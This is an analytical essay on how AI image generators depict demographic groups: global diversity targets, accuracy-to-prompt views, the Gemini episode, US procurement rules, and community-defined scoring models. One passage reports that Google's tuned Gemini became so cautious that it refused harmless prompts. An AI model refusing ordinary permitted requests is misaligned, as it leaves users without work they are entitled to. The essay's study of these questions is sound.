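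OpenAI's two image system cards from 2026 don't report that progress, or any other results on demographic representation. The April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers attempts to produce forbidden pictures, help with biological weapons, and ways of marking pictures as AI-generated. The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 compares safety results with the previous version's in nine policy areas, including sexual content, hate and self-harm. The public therefore can't learn from the cards whether representation has improved since 2025. The missing figures don't show that the practice has ended, because OpenAI may still test representation privately and may still tune its defaults.

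### Three targets that sound global

"One worldwide standard" could mean at least three things. A developer could give every group an equal share of the pictures, match each group's share of the world's population, or guarantee every group a minimum presence. OpenAI's statements and measures point to different standards. Its 2022 announcement suggests population shares, while its entropy measure is highest when shares are equal. The frequency of heterogeneous outputs resembles a very weak minimum, because the presence of anyone outside the largest category raises it.

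The table shows how far the targets differ in an invented world with four groups. It gives the number of people from each group in 100 single-person pictures. The minimum target gives each group 10 pictures and divides the remaining 60 in proportion to population.

| Group | Share of population | Equal shares | Population shares | Minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25 | 60 | 46 |
| B | 20% | 25 | 20 | 22 |
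| C | 15% | 25 | 15 | 19 |
| D | 5% | 25 | 5 | 13 |

No set of pictures can satisfy all three. Matching the population leaves group D with 5 pictures, below the minimum. Equal shares meet the minimum but cut group A from 60 pictures to 25. They also give each member of D twelve times as much weight as each member of A, since D has a twelfth as many people and the same number of pictures.

A generator's score depends on which target the auditor picks. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) measure the largest gap between the generated pictures and a reference population across all the groups examined. In the invented world, a generator that matched the population exactly would have a gap of 0 against population shares and 35 percentage points against equal shares. The measure works with either target, and Jung and colleagues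 describe choosing the reference population as a main challenge.

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters, using written characters rather than pictures. The researchers asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual American chief executives and 49.8% of residents, so for gender, matching the population is almost the same target as equal shares (50.0%).

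They are much further apart for other features. Zheng and colleagues scored characters' race, religion and sexual orientation against the population of the country in the prompt, and then against equal shares. Scores run from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Although the characters stayed the same, switching the target moved the scores for individual combinations of country, role and feature by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model, with some improving and others getting worse. The prompts always named a country, so the study didn't test a worldwide target, but switching to one would also change scores without any change in the characters.

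Another weakness of equal shares, which Zheng and colleagues also point out, is that they depend on how finely people are divided into groups. If an auditor splits group A in half, there are five groups with 20 pictures each. The people who were in group A now get 40 pictures instead of 25, though the population hasn't changed. Under population shares, they get 60 either way. Under the minimum, their count changes less than under equal shares, from 46 to 50.

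A developer who sets a minimum also needs a rule for the remaining pictures, because a set with 70 people from group D and 10 from each of the other groups would satisfy the minimum. A minimum of 10% can cover at most ten groups, which rules out a useful minimum for every combination of features. Jung and colleagues cite a case in which 27 attributes produced more than 7 billion combinations.

The arguments for a worldwide standard don't all support the same target. If a picture with no stated place should represent humanity, groups should appear in proportion to their share of the world's population, but small groups would then almost never appear. Protecting them requires a minimum share. The most defensible standard is probably a modest minimum for a short, published list of groups, with population shares deciding the rest. This treats individuals more equally than giving every group the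 same share, while keeping small groups visible.

### Who chooses the list of groups?

The main objection to any of these targets is that the list of groups comes from a particular culture. OpenAI took its seven racial categories from *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), a collection of 108,501 labelled photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo started with the US Census Bureau's categories, then separated out groups they thought looked clearly distinct, such as Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people, and treated Latino as a race. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few pictures of either group.

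A standard based on this list would therefore apply American categories to the whole world, and would have no category for Samoans. The list also leaves out religion, dress and caste. Caste matters a great deal in India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. That year MIT Technology Review found caste bias in both ChatGPT and OpenAI's video generator, Sora. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), when researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to complete a sentence about who cleans sewage, it often answered "Dalit", the name of a historically oppressed caste.

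Jalal and colleagues, whom OpenAI cited in its 2023 concession, show that whether a system counts as fair can depend on which list of groups is used. Suppose software that sharpens blurry photographs must be equally likely to keep members of every group in that group. If it sometimes turns South Asian faces into East Asian ones, those are errors on a list that separates the two groups, but not on a list that has only "Asian". Asians as a whole then have a lower error rate than South Asians, so white people's error rate can't equal both. Jalal and colleagues prove that no method can meet this requirement on both lists unless it can tell the two Asian groups apart perfectly.

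Supporters of a worldwide standard can reply that every target needs a list of groups, even a target written in Srinagar or Samoa, and that it matters more whether people can see and change the list. People can object if their group is missing from a published list, but this is much harder when the defaults are hidden. The list is also technically easy to revise. Jung and colleagues designed their measure so that auditors can add or redefine groups without changing the formula, and Kärkkäinen and Joo had themselves revised the census list.

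This answers the objection that a list makes a standard arbitrary, but open revision creates other problems. If every category gets an equal share of images, each new category shrinks the others' shares, so groups would have a reason to lobby to be counted separately. Shares based on population avoid this but require comparable data. Zheng and colleagues could match official figures on religion to their models' characters in 11 of 12 countries and regions, but figures on race or ethnicity in only five.

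Auditors also need to recognise a group in a picture. Nizam and Davis wrote prompts using racial categories but measured skin tone in the resulting images, because race can't be read reliably from a face. Caste is even harder to identify from a picture. A worldwide list that has to work with automatic audits will favour features that software can detect, even where people care more about other features.

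## The case for accuracy to the request and the place

No worldwide list of groups is likely to satisfy everyone, so a developer might prefer not to set diversity targets. On this view, a generator should follow the user's words and the facts of the setting, and add no variety of its own. Someone who asks for two Norwegian nuns should get exactly that, and someone who asks for a bus queue in Lima should get people who could plausibly be waiting there.

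The view has two forms. Obedience means drawing what the user specified and changing nothing. Population matching means that when a prompt names a place, the people shown roughly match the makeup of its population. The two usually agree, but a user who asks for a Black Viking gets one under obedience and probably not under population matching.

Following the prompt leaves the user in charge and makes mistakes easy to spot, since anyone can compare the picture with the prompt. Matching the local population relies on figures from the place depicted, so a developer in California doesn't have to decide what counts as variety in Kashmir.

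### Google's mistake

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated images of people. It switched the feature off about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

The feature used the image model Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world. Raghavan gave the examples of users asking for a picture of football players or of someone walking a dog, who probably don't want to see people of only one ethnicity.

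*Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study prompted by the Gemini episode, reports that users found Black Vikings and Asian Nazis that nobody had asked for. Raghavan, whose post doesn't list the faulty pictures, blamed tuning that "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" and a model that had become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. He accepted that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that, and that pictures of particular cultures and historical periods should be accurate.

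Google accepted the accuracy view only in part. It gave up showing a range of people for prompts that specify a person, a culture or a period, but Raghavan still defended doing so for prompts about football players or someone walking a dog. The episode is good evidence against adding variety without checking the setting, but much weaker evidence about prompts with no setting. Raghavan also didn't explain in the post how the tuning worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault lay in prompt revision, the image model or both.

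### The American order on "woke AI"

Seventeen months later, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on government purchasing of AI, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it, he criticizes "one major AI model" for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. He doesn't name the model, but the examples resemble those in the reports about Gemini.

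Google and the order give different causes for the problem. Raghavan described a rule that was applied too broadly. The order attributes the problem to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy, and it criticizes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" in general. Under that wording, adding variety to pictures of dog walkers could be as objectionable as adding it to pictures of Vikings.

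The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. It restricts which large language models federal agencies may buy, using two principles:

- Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual prompts truthfully and to give priority to historical accuracy.
- Ideological neutrality forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

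Vendors can meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A company could therefore argue that it may instruct a model to vary the people in pictures if users can read the instruction, but this argument is risky because the order opposes such instructions.

It is also unclear how far the order applies to image generators. It defines a large language model by its natural-language responses, which an image model working alone doesn't produce. But in systems with prompt revision, a language model writes the description given to the image model, so the definition could cover the step where a diversity instruction takes effect.

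On 11 December 2025, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), issued guidance to agencies titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies buying language models must at least ask for a usage policy, a technical summary such as a system card, help for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask about system prompts and bias test results. Vought told agencies buying image tools to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

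Agencies were still working out the details in October 2026. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, had issued a contract clause effective 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) says the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual prompts accurately. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time.

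The Pentagon was firmer, calling compliance with the White House directives mandatory in a 20 October memo that also includes contract templates each military department can adapt, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

None of these documents specifies whom a generator should draw when a federal employee asks for a picture of a doctor. The employee isn't asking for factual information, so the truth-seeking principle hardly applies. The neutrality principle applies only once someone has decided which mix of doctors is neutral.

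### Does adding diversity make pictures less accurate?

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this soon after the Gemini episode in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They built 756 test cases, 600 for race and 156 for gender, each pairing a historical event with a kind of participant. They used a language model to list events from many periods and cultures, then to label which groups had taken part, based on Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

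The team asked DALL·E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion for pictures showing the participants' faces. They then repeated the requests with a diversity instruction: either a request for people "from diverse racial groups" or a statement that anyone could fill the role whatever their skin colour or race. Software trained on the FairFace photographs sorted the faces into the seven racial categories that OpenAI also used.

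The main score for each picture is the share of the seven categories that the model correctly showed or left out. The table gives DALL·E 3's results on race. The last column, converted from another of the team's measures, shows how many more groups a picture included, on average, than the historical record.

| Instruction added to the request | Categories right | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
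| None | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Diverse racial groups, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Anyone can fill the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| Anyone can fill the role, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Either diversity instruction lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points in one model and by three to five points in Stable Diffusion. Wan and colleagues call this loss the factuality tax. Their gender results are less reliable because one row of figures is identical for the two models, which looks like a copying error.

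DALL·E 3 was also inaccurate without diversity instructions, so removing them wouldn't be enough to make historical pictures accurate. Without them, its average score was below 71%, which is what a picture would get for showing only East Asian people at an event where everyone was white. Such a picture would still get five of the seven categories right.

Some of the apparent inaccuracy probably comes from the FairFace software. When Huang and colleagues checked it on 100 generated pictures, it got race wrong about 20% of the time. If a picture shows six people from one group and the software has a 20% chance of misclassifying each face, it will report at least one group that isn't there 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). The drop after each instruction is more trustworthy than the starting level, because the same software scored the pictures before and after.

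DALL·E 3's starting level may also reflect diversity tuning, since OpenAI's system revises prompts automatically. But Stable Diffusion, which has no such step, started at a similar 63.7%.

The study's most encouraging results came from having another language model read relevant Wikipedia passages and add facts from them to the request. This raised accuracy above the level with no diversity instruction. Telling the language model to think step by step without the passages worked less well. Sometimes it correctly inferred that only men had attended an event but still proposed including women. For well-documented events, then, the tax results largely from giving the generator a diversity instruction without facts.

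### A proof with a narrow reach

Huang and colleagues, whose paper now has the title *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, proved that accuracy and evenness must conflict in a certain kind of test. Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of them correct, and a model gives the correct one with frequency a. The answers are most varied when the wrong ones are equally common. The entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, then can't exceed

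−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With four racial groups, a model that is right 25% of the time can spread its images evenly across the groups and score 1. A model that is right 70% of the time can score at most 0.68, and one that is always right scores 0.

The proof is sound, but it holds only when a prompt has one correct group to depict. That is nearly true of "the signers of the Declaration of Independence." Peru's doctors, however, belong to several groups, so accuracy requires some variety for prompts like "a doctor in Peru." A generator that always drew the largest group would be inaccurate as well as monotonous.

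The proof also allows a model to be accurate on some prompts and even-handed on others, which is what Huang's team wanted. They took 19 American statistics, including income, crime and life expectancy, and wrote two kinds of prompt about each. In the factual prompts, they defined a statistic and asked for a portrait of a person representing its highest or lowest rate. In the others, they described a situation, such as "someone who is most likely to engage in shoplifting", where a general statistic shouldn't determine how an individual looks. Four image models (Midjourney, DALL·E 3, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX 1.1 Pro) made 20 pictures for each prompt.

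On the factual prompts, the models drew the correct race 22.5% to 30.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. For gender, they were correct 48.9% to 58.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. DALL·E 3 did best on both. Since the models were hardly using the statistics, the experiment couldn't show them giving up accuracy for diversity.

The test is also a poor guide to accuracy, because the group with the highest rate of something may not include most of the people affected. If 10% of a country's people belong to group A, with a poverty rate of 30%, and 90% belong to group B, with a rate of 10%, then three-quarters of poor people belong to group B, even though group A has the higher rate. Under Huang's test, a generator should always represent poverty with someone from group A, but a population-matched picture of a poor person would usually show someone from group B.

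Under the study's "fairness" score, a model that draws only men gets full marks for gender, because its pictures don't change between the highest and lowest rates. Midjourney's 99% for gender fairness on the situation prompts therefore doesn't mean it drew equal numbers of men and women.

### What generators show when a prompt names a place

Population matching depends on whether a generator can depict a place accurately. The main studies of this have looked at buildings, objects and landmarks rather than people, so they provide only indirect evidence about population matching.

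In 2023, Basu, Babu and Pruthi surveyed 540 people in 27 countries for *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*. Each participant saw 80 pictures generated by DALL·E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion, showing ten common things, including houses, weddings and kitchens. Half of the prompts named the participant's country. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected their surroundings.

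When the prompt didn't name a country, the average score was 2.39. The United States scored highest at 3.35, followed by India at 3.24. Greece and Japan scored lowest, at about 1.9. Scores tended to be higher for countries with larger populations (a correlation of 0.64) and were almost unrelated to income per person. Naming the country raised the average to 3.49.

That improvement is real, but the prompts asked for a "typical" house or wedding in each country, so pictures score well when local people recognise them. Eight pictures of the same typical Japanese kitchen could all score 5, because the ratings don't measure whether a set of pictures covers the range of kitchens in Japan.

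Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured that range in *GeoDiv*. They used the image model FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion to make 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things in 16 countries, 250 for each combination of model, thing and country. Every prompt named the country, as in "a photo of a house in Nigeria". Another AI model then answered questions about each picture, such as what the walls were made of and what kind of road was visible. Its answers agreed with those of human annotators 86% of the time.

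If a question has n possible answers and the pictures' answers have entropy H, calculated with natural logarithms, the diversity score is

(e^H − 1) / (n − 1)

The term e^H is the Hill number, which ecologists use to express diversity as an effective number of species. The score is 0 when every picture has the same answer and 1 when all the answers are equally common. In pictures from one version of Stable Diffusion, 88% of British houses were brick. If there were three possible materials and the other two had 6% each, the score would be about 0.28.

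The actual scores were low, averaging 0.47 for the objects shown and 0.33 for their backgrounds across countries. The same version of Stable Diffusion depicted 99% of Egyptian houses as stone. Across all four models, 77% of the cars pictured in Nigeria were on or near dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of those pictured in the United States were on or near paved roads.

None of this proves that the pictures are inaccurate. GeoDiv gives higher scores to an even spread of answers, whatever the country is like. If 88% of real British houses were brick, an accurate set of pictures would get the same poor score. The models also drew India, Nigeria and Colombia as poorer (an average affluence rating of 2.31 out of 5) than Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (3.53), but these countries do differ in wealth.

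The team also scored GeoDE, a crowdsourced collection of real photographs from many countries, and this comparison is better evidence. Objects scored 0.60 in the photographs and 0.44 in the generated images, while backgrounds scored 0.42 and 0.31. GeoDE isn't a random sample of the world, but the gaps suggest that generators leave out variety that exists in the places they depict.

A smaller study shows how a set of individually accurate pictures can mislead. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, gave OpenAI's models the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" in 30 separate sessions each. St. Stephen's Cathedral was the main landmark in 29 of GPT Image 1's 30 pictures, and the other picture showed a different church. By a version of the Hill number that gives extra weight to common landmarks, the effective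 number of landmarks in the set was about 1.07.

St. Stephen's is accurate in a picture of Vienna, so a check of any single picture would accept it. The failure is visible only across the whole set, as it would be with a generator that drew every Kashmiri woman in a hijab.

Newer models weren't consistently more or less varied. DALL·E 2 had the most even spread of landmarks by the ordinary Hill number, although a third of its pictures had no recognisable landmark. When Liu and colleagues counted similar landmarks, such as two churches, as partly the same, GPT Image 1.5 scored highest on most versions of the measure that emphasise common landmarks. Revised prompts also mentioned a wider range of landmarks than the pictures showed. Population matching could therefore fail even if a language model writes prompts with the right mix of people, because the image model could still narrow that mix.

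### When the prompt is silent

A prompt like "a doctor" doesn't mention sex, religion or skin tone, so a generator can't follow the user's wishes about them. If the developer adds nothing, those details depend on the training data, and in Balestri's audit the result was almost no dark-skinned people. A user who typed "a person" asked for neither that result nor a diverse range of people.

Developers choose and filter the training data, decide how long to train on it, and know roughly what a model's defaults are before they release it. Leaving a known default in place is also a decision about whom to show. This makes it hard for a supporter of obedience to argue that developers are responsible for what they add but not for what the data contains.

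The reply is stronger when the concern is deception because, unlike a default, a hidden instruction changes the user's words without telling them. But that is a reason to disclose the instruction, which the American order also allows in principle, rather than to have none.

When a prompt names a place, population matching can determine the features the prompt doesn't specify. But it is itself a diversity target, and it requires intervention. To make images of doctors in Lima match the population, developers would have to add details that users didn't type or retrain the model until it produced the right mix. Someone who objects to any unrequested change can't also demand population matching, so the two forms of the accuracy view conflict over the most common kind of prompt.

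When a prompt names neither a person nor a place, there is no population to match except perhaps the world's, and matching that would be similar to OpenAI's 2022 goal.

### Which population?

Naming a place in the prompt doesn't always settle which population the pictures should match. "Kashmir", for example, can mean the Kashmir Valley or the wider region. Matched to the 2011 census figures for all ages, a set of 100 pictures would contain about 96 Muslims for the Valley, 68 for the former state of Jammu and Kashmir, and 14 for India as a whole.

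The target depends on which group and period the images should represent, as well as on where the boundary is drawn. Pictures of surgeons in Mumbai could match the demographics of the city's surgeons or of its residents. Matching the surgeons is more literal, but it reproduces whatever has kept some groups out of the profession. Pictures of worshippers leaving a mosque should match the worshippers rather than the neighbourhood's residents. For a street in 1950, the generator would need population data from around that year, which many places don't have.

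The accuracy view is strongest for historical scenes with known participants, because they avoid most of these problems. Records show who signed the Declaration of Independence, for example, but there is no such record for an imaginary bus queue. An image of the queue can be accurate only relative to a population that has already been chosen.

### How small groups disappear

A generator that matches a population perfectly will still leave small groups out of most sets of pictures. If a group makes up a share p of the population, and each picture shows one person chosen at random, the chance that at least one of n pictures shows someone from the group is

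1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If pictures are drawn in proportion to the population, a set of four has about an 11.5% chance (1 − 0.97⁴) of showing at least one member of a group that makes up 3% of it. Sikhs are roughly 3% of the population in the Jammu region. A user would need 99 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

| Share of population | Chance of appearing in 4 pictures | Pictures needed for a 95% chance |
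|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 299 |
| 3% | 11.5% | 99 |
| 10% | 34.4% | 29 |
| 30% | 76.0% | 9 |

Someone who believes in population matching can accept these numbers. Most groups of four people in Jammu don't include a Sikh, so most sets of four pictures shouldn't either. Across a million pictures, about 30,000 Sikhs would appear. On this view, no group has been left out, because four pictures are only a small sample.

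Most users see only a small sample, so each of them could receive a fair draw and still conclude that everyone in Jammu belongs to one of two religions. Pictures of crowds reduce this problem in a way that portraits don't. Four street scenes with 25 people each show 100 people, so a group that makes up 3% of the population has about a 95% chance of appearing if the generator draws each person independently.

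The calculation also overestimates the variety of real generators' output, because it assumes random draws in the right proportions. The sets of landmark and house images in the studies above were much more uniform than such draws would be. A generator that favours the most common type could show a 3% group far less than 3% of the time, or never.

### Asking for more variety

The natural reply is that users who want variety can ask for it. A teacher who needs a picture of a Sikh family in Jammu can type those words, and a generator that follows the prompt will produce one. Relying on requests also respects users who don't want variety, or who want a kind that no developer has thought of.

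The 2023 survey gives this reply some support. Naming the country in the prompt raised the ratings in all 27 countries, and Japan's rose from 1.95 to 3.55, slightly above the American score of 3.54. But American participants already rated the pictures at 3.35 when no country was named, so Japanese users had to ask for a result that Americans nearly got by default. The results were also uneven, as Chile, Israel and New Zealand were still only at about 3.1 with the country named.

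Naming a place in a prompt may not bring out the variety within it. All 160,000 pictures in the GeoDiv study came from prompts that named a country, and the sets still showed little variety. A user who wants something other than the default Egyptian house has to ask for a particular kind, and so has to know what kinds there are. Users also have to know who lives in a place, and someone in Oslo making a leaflet about Jammu may not know that Sikhs live there.

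Users who don't know what to ask for could ask for diversity in general, but Wan's team found that such requests made historical pictures less accurate. Dai and colleagues found that specific requests can also fail when they go against a model's strongest stereotypes.

Better software could reduce these problems. A generator could look up the place, as in the Wikipedia experiment, and then ask the user whether to vary religion, dress or age before drawing anything. The user would stay in control, and no instructions would be hidden. But many people would find the questions tiresome, and someone would still have to decide which differences to offer. For Jammu, for example, a menu built around skin tone would be little use to the teacher who needs to know about Sikhs.

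People who see only the finished pictures can't request what goes in them. The families who receive the leaflet from Oslo, including any from Jammu, see whatever its designer thought to request.

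## The case for letting communities define their own representation

Locally defined pluralism, unlike a worldwide standard or the accuracy view, would give the families who receive the charity's leaflet a say in its pictures. The people depicted would decide which differences among them matter and what a good picture of them looks like. For example, people in Jammu would set the standards for pictures of Jammu, and blind Kenyans would set them for pictures of blind Kenyans.

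One argument for letting communities define their own representation is that insiders notice things outsiders miss. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which evaluators from outside a region tended to prefer exaggerated, stereotyped pictures of it and to overlook realistic ones.

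Qadri and colleagues also argue that no fact settles what should appear when someone asks for an "Indian" or an "American", so somebody has to choose. At present, AI researchers choose, along with anonymous evaluators who often know little about the culture. The people depicted usually know more about it than the developer does, and they live with the impressions the pictures leave. That is a reason to give them a say, though not necessarily the only say, since the user and the picture's audience have an interest too.

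### What a picture means to the people in it

Most tests of image generators are what Qadri and colleagues call thin evaluation, which scores observable features, such as skin tone, against a fixed list. In thick evaluation, people from the culture depicted explain what an image means to them. The terms come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the example of a wink. A thin description records only that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains whether the person was flirting, sharing a secret or making fun of somebody else's wink.

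In the South Asian workshops that included the participant from Kashmir, people judged pictures in five ways:

- Incorrectness means getting a real object wrong. Sri Lankan participants couldn't get an accurate picture of the Lotus Tower, their country's tallest structure.
- Missingness means leaving out what people expect to see. One participant complained that pictures of Sri Lanka never showed a beach, although "we are an island".
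- Specificity concerns whether the details belong to this culture or to another one. A Pakistani participant thought the long dresses and hijabs in one picture looked more Arab.
- Coherence concerns whether the parts of a scene belong together. An Indian participant objected to people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, because nobody does that there.
- Connotation is what a picture suggests beyond what it shows. In Pakistan, participants saw a Western stereotype in pictures where every man had a beard.

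A fixed list works well for incorrectness, since there is only one Lotus Tower, and Qadri and colleagues want to keep thin tests for such cases. It works badly for connotation, because software could count the beards, but no one could tell from the count why they bothered people.

The participants' standards also varied with place and time. An Indian woman said of the clothes in one picture that she would wear them in her village but not in the city. A Pakistani man thought some pictures showed the Pakistan of the 1970s.

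Participants sometimes worked out a standard by arguing. When a Pakistani woman defended pictures of women in traditional dress as typical of the culture, a male participant replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one in four could show a woman "from a modern society". He was proposing a diversity target whose category and number came from someone in the place depicted.

Some people would ask for flattering pictures of their community, but others would want true ones. One participant in Pakistan predicted that officials and ambassadors would want a cleaned-up version of the country, but said that he and others wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in.

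The harder objection is that thick evaluation takes time and money and is difficult to scale, which Qadri and colleagues accept. They reply that cultures differ too much for a single method to scale across all of them, which may be true but doesn't help a developer who has to test a new model soon. Researchers also can't simply turn what they learned in the workshops into a reusable checklist, because some participants couldn't explain their judgements beyond saying that "there's a vibe".

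### A library of 400 photographs

Researchers at Microsoft have tried to record a community's standard for how it is depicted in a set of photographs that software can reuse. They began with disability. In eight focus groups reported in *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), 25 people with disabilities found that image generators kept producing reductive stereotypes.

Thieme and colleagues worked with three organisations. Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa supports more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments in Kenya, the Short Stature Society of Kenya has more than 600 members, and Little People of America, for people with dwarfism, has more than 7,500. The researchers didn't assume that people with the same disability would have the same standard for representation. Blind people in Kenya and the United States, for example, may use different equipment and want to show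 the world different things.

Each organisation received payment, and its project lead spent three days a week on the work for three months. The leads began by choosing about ten photographs and explaining what made each one good. They then arranged their main themes as a mock magazine, consulted members, and collected about 400 photographs under themes such as education and work. For each photograph, the lead wrote down why it belonged and labelled the important people and objects.

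The organisations had different ideas of diversity. The Kenyan group for people with vision impairments wanted to include the range from low vision to total blindness, and life in both towns and the countryside. The Kenyan short-stature group wanted to show the languages, clothes and traditions of 42 tribes. The American group emphasised age, race, family type and the roughly 400 types of dwarfism. Two groups of people with similar conditions chose different kinds of diversity, which is good evidence that a target written for one might not suit the other. Some of the contrast may come from the individual leads, since each organisation had only one.

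Building the library could also correct an organisation's own assumptions. The lead for the Kenyan vision-impairment group had assumed that visually impaired people didn't farm. After meeting many who did, he added farming to the library.

A public library of photographs carries risks for the people in it. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, point to people who used image generators to create fake influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. They helped the same three organisations write their own licences, starting from the standard Creative Commons clauses and adding permitted uses, restrictions for particular industries and commitments to respectful representation. Controlling how others use a library is harder for a community than deciding what goes into it, and the organisations still worried about how anyone would monitor and enforce these terms.

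### From photographs to a score

*Community Scorers* are AI models that predict how a community would rate a picture of its members. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes how researchers built one for each of the three organisations:

1. They drew 100 prompts at random from the library, spread evenly across its themes.
2. Three image generators made one picture for each prompt, or 300 in all. The generators also received the library's labels and the region, such as Kenya.
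3. The researchers screened out the most offensive pictures, to spare the leads from seeing them.
4. The project lead rated each picture from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) for how well it represented the community.
5. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small model that handles both text and pictures, to predict the ratings.

The leads gave one overall rating because they found it difficult to separate a picture's faults or rank them. For instance, they couldn't consistently say whether it was worse to make an adult with a disability look like a child or to leave out the disability.

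An overall rating can also reflect things a checklist would miss. Thieme and colleagues report that the Kenyan lead rated a picture of a person of short stature at a blackboard as bad because the person looked like a child in a uniform and the stool was a kind she thought people could easily fall off. The picture would have passed a checklist that only required a stool.

The scorer is a function φ. Given a picture x and its prompt p, it returns a score:

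φ(x, p) = s, where s is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible score for a picture. Its loss for that picture is −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to the lead's actual rating. The loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if that probability is 50%, and 3.0 if it is 5%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The researchers trained on 70% of the ratings and used the rest to choose the best version of the model.

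They then wrote 40 simpler prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and had the same generators make new pictures. The leads rated 90 to 120 of these per community, which let the researchers test the scorers on unseen pictures.

### How well the scorers predicted the ratings

The main measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It looks at every pair of pictures and asks whether the scorer and the lead put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D are in the opposite order, then, leaving ties aside,

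τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If a lead and a scorer rank four pictures and disagree about one of the six pairs, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

The table compares the Community Scorers with four alternatives. CLIPScore and LLaVAScore measure how well a picture matches its prompt, while CAIRE measures cultural relevance. The untrained scorer is Phi-4-Multimodal without training on the lead's ratings.

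| Method | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Untrained scorer | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.50 would mean that the scorer put 75% of pairs in the same order as the lead. A tau of 0.35 would mean about 68% and a tau of 0.22 about 61%, while guessing would give 50%. These percentages are only approximate because ties are common on a five-point scale. The American scorer was useful, but the one for Kenyans with vision impairments was not much better than guessing.

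All three Community Scorers did significantly better than the untrained model, so training on the leads' ratings clearly helped. Their advantage over LLaVAScore, which the researchers treat as the strongest ready-made metric, is less certain. Because the researchers tested three communities, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. The p-values were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03, so none of the differences was significant. All three favoured the Community Scorers, and a larger test might confirm the advantage. For Kenyans with vision impairments, though, CAIRE came closer to the Community Scorer than LLaVAScore did, scoring within 0.05 of it.

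Each scorer learned from the ratings of only one person, the community's lead. The researchers defend this by treating the lead as the community's chosen representative rather than as a sample of its opinions. The lead for the Kenyan vision-impairment group had held a workshop with 16 people, visited schools and consulted more than 50 members in all. That consultation gives the lead's ratings more authority than an anonymous worker's, but it doesn't show that other members would have given the same ratings.

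The same lead rated some pictures again six months later, and his agreement with his earlier ratings was 0.54, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The scorer's agreement with him on new pictures was 0.24, so his inconsistency probably explains only part of the scorer's weak performance.

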